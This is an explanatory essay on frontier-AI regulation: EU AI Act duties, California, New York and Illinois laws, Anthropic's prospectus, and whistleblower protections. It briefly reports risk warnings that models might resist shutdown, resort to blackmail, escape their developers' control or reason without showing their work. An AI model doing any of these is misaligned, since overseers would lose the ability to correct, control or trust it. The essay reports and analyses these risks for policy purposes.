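The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Leaked figures imply that GPT-4's training took 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

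Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with some exceptions for open models, must prepare technical documentation that covers details such as the model's architecture, size, training method and computing power. The European Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content. European officials can therefore obtain most of the design facts that companies stopped publishing after GPT-4, but the public gets only the summary. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

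A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the act and show how it does so by other means.

Companies that accepted the safety chapter give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally a full report on each model by the time they release it. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The companies publish summaries of the framework and model reports only when and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material.

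In 2025, researchers asked companies to measure monitorability. The code also has companies report it in a filing to the AI Office, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. That filing may be enough for a regulator to act on one model, but it doesn't warn other governments and companies the way the Astra leak did.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which might be enough to change a decision about a release. But the Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use it. Outsiders may find this hard to judge later, too. For example, the Commission won't say when OpenAI reported the wiki incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline.

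### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it largely follows SB 53 and covers the same large developers, but it requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | New York (RAISE Act) |
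|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each model | Summary of training content; some summaries of safety documents | Much the same as in California |
| What goes to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents | Full framework and model reports; technical documents on request; incidents | Incidents |
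| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to report how much they were involved in assessing each model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that they weren't involved at all.

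An annual audit should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it, but it is less suited to catching a dangerous model before release. If a company releases a new model every three months and an auditor visits once a year, three of every four models may reach customers before the auditor has looked at them. An audit could also have the same limits on scope, access and publication as the voluntary reviews.

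### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. It listed on Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. Google and Meta were already public, while OpenAI remained private.

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material information, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the prospectus without proving the company meant to deceive them. After listing, the company must file quarterly and annual reports and disclose certain major events within four business days.

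Companies can omit information with less legal risk after the prospectus than in it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule merely by saying nothing. An investor has to show that the silence made something the company did say misleading. A developer that tells investors it tests every model before using it internally therefore takes a much greater legal risk by skipping a test than one that never mentions testing.

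Anthropic's filing runs to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the filing's warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of, because a warning helps defend them if an investor later sues. So the list doesn't show how likely the company thinks each risk is. Important warnings can also get lost in such a long list, as Grossman feared.

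In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus written for the public. Chakravorti's complaint is really about the law, which judges whether a risk is material by whether it would matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to pay $20 million because its agents broke into a foreign government's website. That is 0.002% of its value, and a reasonable investor might not care, although the citizens whose records were on the site would. The breach could become material if it seemed likely to lead to new regulation, but only because of the cost to shareholders.

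The filing is more useful on governance, where the case for secrecy is weakest. According to thezvi, it shows that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its mission. It also shows that the company's plans depend on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Both facts matter to anyone judging whether Anthropic would pause to deal with a danger.

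Listing also gives employees some protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from retaliating against staff who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this may cover people at listed AI companies. An Anthropic employee who found that the company's prospectus misdescribed its safety tests could tell her manager, the SEC or Congress. If the prospectus was accurate but the tests were inadequate, the Act probably wouldn't protect her.

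A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, pays people whose information leads the SEC to impose penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The act also protects people who report to the SEC from retaliation, including at private companies such as OpenAI. In both cases, the report must concern a violation of securities law.

### Which employees have protection

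SB 53 has its own whistleblower rules. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Senate, 2025) would create the first federal whistleblower protection specifically for people who work on AI. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who had challenged OpenAI over its contracts, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

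| | SB 53 | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders, directors and people who help them | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the act that has happened or is very likely to | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", or a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI |
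| To whom | A manager, certain colleagues, the attorney general or a federal authority | An internal channel or an authority; the public in limited cases | A manager or someone else inside with power to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |
| Remedies | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief, with details left to each country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
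| Can a contract waive the right? | The developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report | No | No, and it can't force the employee into arbitration first |

All three make it easier for an employee to prove her case. In California, for example, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That could matter a great deal in a case like the "adult mode" dismissal, where the company has most of the evidence.

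SB 53 covers the fewest people. Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, so he probably wouldn't have qualified while he was at Anthropic. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law covers and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other employees are still protected under an older part of California's labour code if they report a breach of the law to a manager or a government agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and described its whistleblower protections as clear, and they are clear enough for a member of a safety team. But an engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job is protected only if she can point to a law that the company is breaking.

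SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. These duties make the channel better than one the company could ignore, but the right to use it is also limited to employees who deal with critical safety incidents.

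### How bad the danger has to be

When a danger breaks no law, California protects an employee who warns about it only if the danger is catastrophic. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

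The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many smaller incidents. If a model contributed to 100 separate accidents that each seriously injured ten people, none of the accidents would count, even though 1,000 people were injured. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a hospital, that apparently wouldn't count either, however many patients died, because a human was supervising the model.

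The federal bill protects someone who reasonably believes that the company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a particular kind of harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this protection the bill's most important feature because the whistleblower doesn't have to identify a broken law.

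Companies could object that the phrase is vague. Half the staff of a frontier developer may believe their work is dangerous, and a manager might reasonably want to know which complaints have legal force. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used almost the same words for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe. In one case, Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling the Washington Post that her force was short of officers and that the public was less safe as a result. In 2010 a federal appeals court directed officials applying the test to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She won her job back the next year. New York already applies a similar standard to private employers, so the federal bill would extend a familiar rule.

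The test would still be harder to apply to AI. Anyone can count police officers, and past accidents give some idea of what happens when there are too few. An engineer who believes there is a 5% chance that a model will cause a disaster within ten years is describing very serious harm that is neither likely nor imminent. A court might find the danger too speculative to be "specific". She would do better to report a particular failed test and the company's response than a general fear.

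### One warning under three laws

Suppose an engineer works on making a model better at writing software. She finds that it can guide an unskilled criminal through shutting down a hospital's computers, and estimates that the attack might kill ten patients. Her company has assessed the model and followed its published framework, and it plans to release the model in a week. She tells her manager, then a regulator, and finally a journalist.

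In California, SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee outside the safety team who expects a criminal to use her company's model in an attack that kills ten people, whether she tells her manager, the attorney general or a journalist. She isn't responsible for critical safety incidents, ten deaths are below the law's threshold, and a person would be directing the attack. The state's older labour code doesn't help unless she has reasonable cause to believe that releasing the model is illegal. If she worked on the safety team and expected the model to kill 60 people in an attack without human supervision, SB 53 would protect her when she told her manager or the attorney general, but not when she told a journalist.

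Now suppose she works in Paris. The directive covers her whatever her job is, but it protects reports of breaches, and the release may be lawful. Her best argument is that the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks, and that her employer hasn't done enough. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe this, so she can keep her protection even if she is wrong. The company's official reporting channel is safer than a chat with her manager, which may not count everywhere as a report. She could also go straight to the authorities, such as the AI Office, which has run a whistleblowing tool since November 2025.

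The directive would protect her conversation with the journalist only in some circumstances. She would normally have to report to the authorities first and give them three months to act, or six in some cases. Because the model ships in a week, she would instead have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent or obvious, or that the authorities were unlikely to deal with it. A lawyer could probably make that case for a hospital attack, but she would be taking a considerable risk.

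The federal bill would protect her first two steps wherever in the United States she worked, as long as she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company's response was inadequate. It would also protect her for telling any member of Congress, but not for telling the journalist. By contrast, the law for government employees covered Chambers even though she made her disclosure to a newspaper.

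There is reason to treat the press differently from regulators, who can keep a company's secrets. Newspapers also shouldn't publish descriptions of how to attack hospitals. But regulators sometimes do nothing, and the American bill gives an employee whom they ignore no other protected way to disclose. The European approach, which allows publication after the authorities have failed to act, seems better, perhaps with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

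None of the three laws names outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to. If one of the three dismissed OpenAI researchers had taken an unauthorised warning to METR, the federal bill would not have protected that disclosure, though it would probably have protected a report to a senior executive. A legislature could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients, on condition that they protect trade secrets as a regulator would.

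### What the federal bill leaves out

Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, argues that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do. He calls the bill "a critical tool" for learning when AI poses a substantial danger (Senator Coons's office, 2025). The bill resembles laws that Congress has passed for other risky industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 (Princeton CITP, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

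The bill might also have helped some of the OpenAI employees who spoke out. It protects internal reports of security weaknesses, such as Aschenbrenner's memo, if they go to someone with the power to act, though OpenAI could still have argued that it dismissed him for something else. Under the bill, an agreement like OpenAI's 2024 exit papers could not have waived a former employee's right to report to the government, although it might still have barred them from criticising the company in public.

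AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but wants it to cover more than employees and contractors. As the table shows, the European directive already does, and it also protects people who help a whistleblower.

The bill's limited compensation may be a more serious gap. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for a year could recover $600,000 in double back pay. If she also lost $1.5 million in unvested shares, she would have to persuade a court to include them in her damages, because the bill doesn't mention equity. The bill also offers no reward, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes. The studies of the False Claims Act suggest that the lack of a reward will reduce the number of reports without making the remaining ones more reliable. But a reward would need large penalties to pay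 for it. If California gave whistleblowers 30% of what it collected under SB 53, they would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in early November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

In June, Grassley and Coons had also proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Democrats then won both chambers, and disputes over military spending and Iran made the outcome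 harder to predict, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, legislators were still working on the final text. The AI proposals getting the most attention concerned chip exports to China, and it was unclear whether the whistleblower protections would survive.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some of these laws. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President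 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In Congress, the main proposal began in June as a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and overridden state laws on model development for three years. At the maximum rate, the penalties would exceed California's maximum for a single violation on the second day. But the draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

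The draft's safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would replace the state frontier laws with federal duties on the same subjects. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan's rewrite would leave stronger state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to improve AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

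Technology companies want one national rule because complying with many different ones is expensive. Their trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. It also estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, since they cover only a few rich companies and New York largely copied California. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own.

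A federal minimum would still leave room for argument over whether a state's law was stronger. For example, Congress might require a report within 72 hours for a narrow set of incidents, while a state allowed 15 days for a much broader set. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
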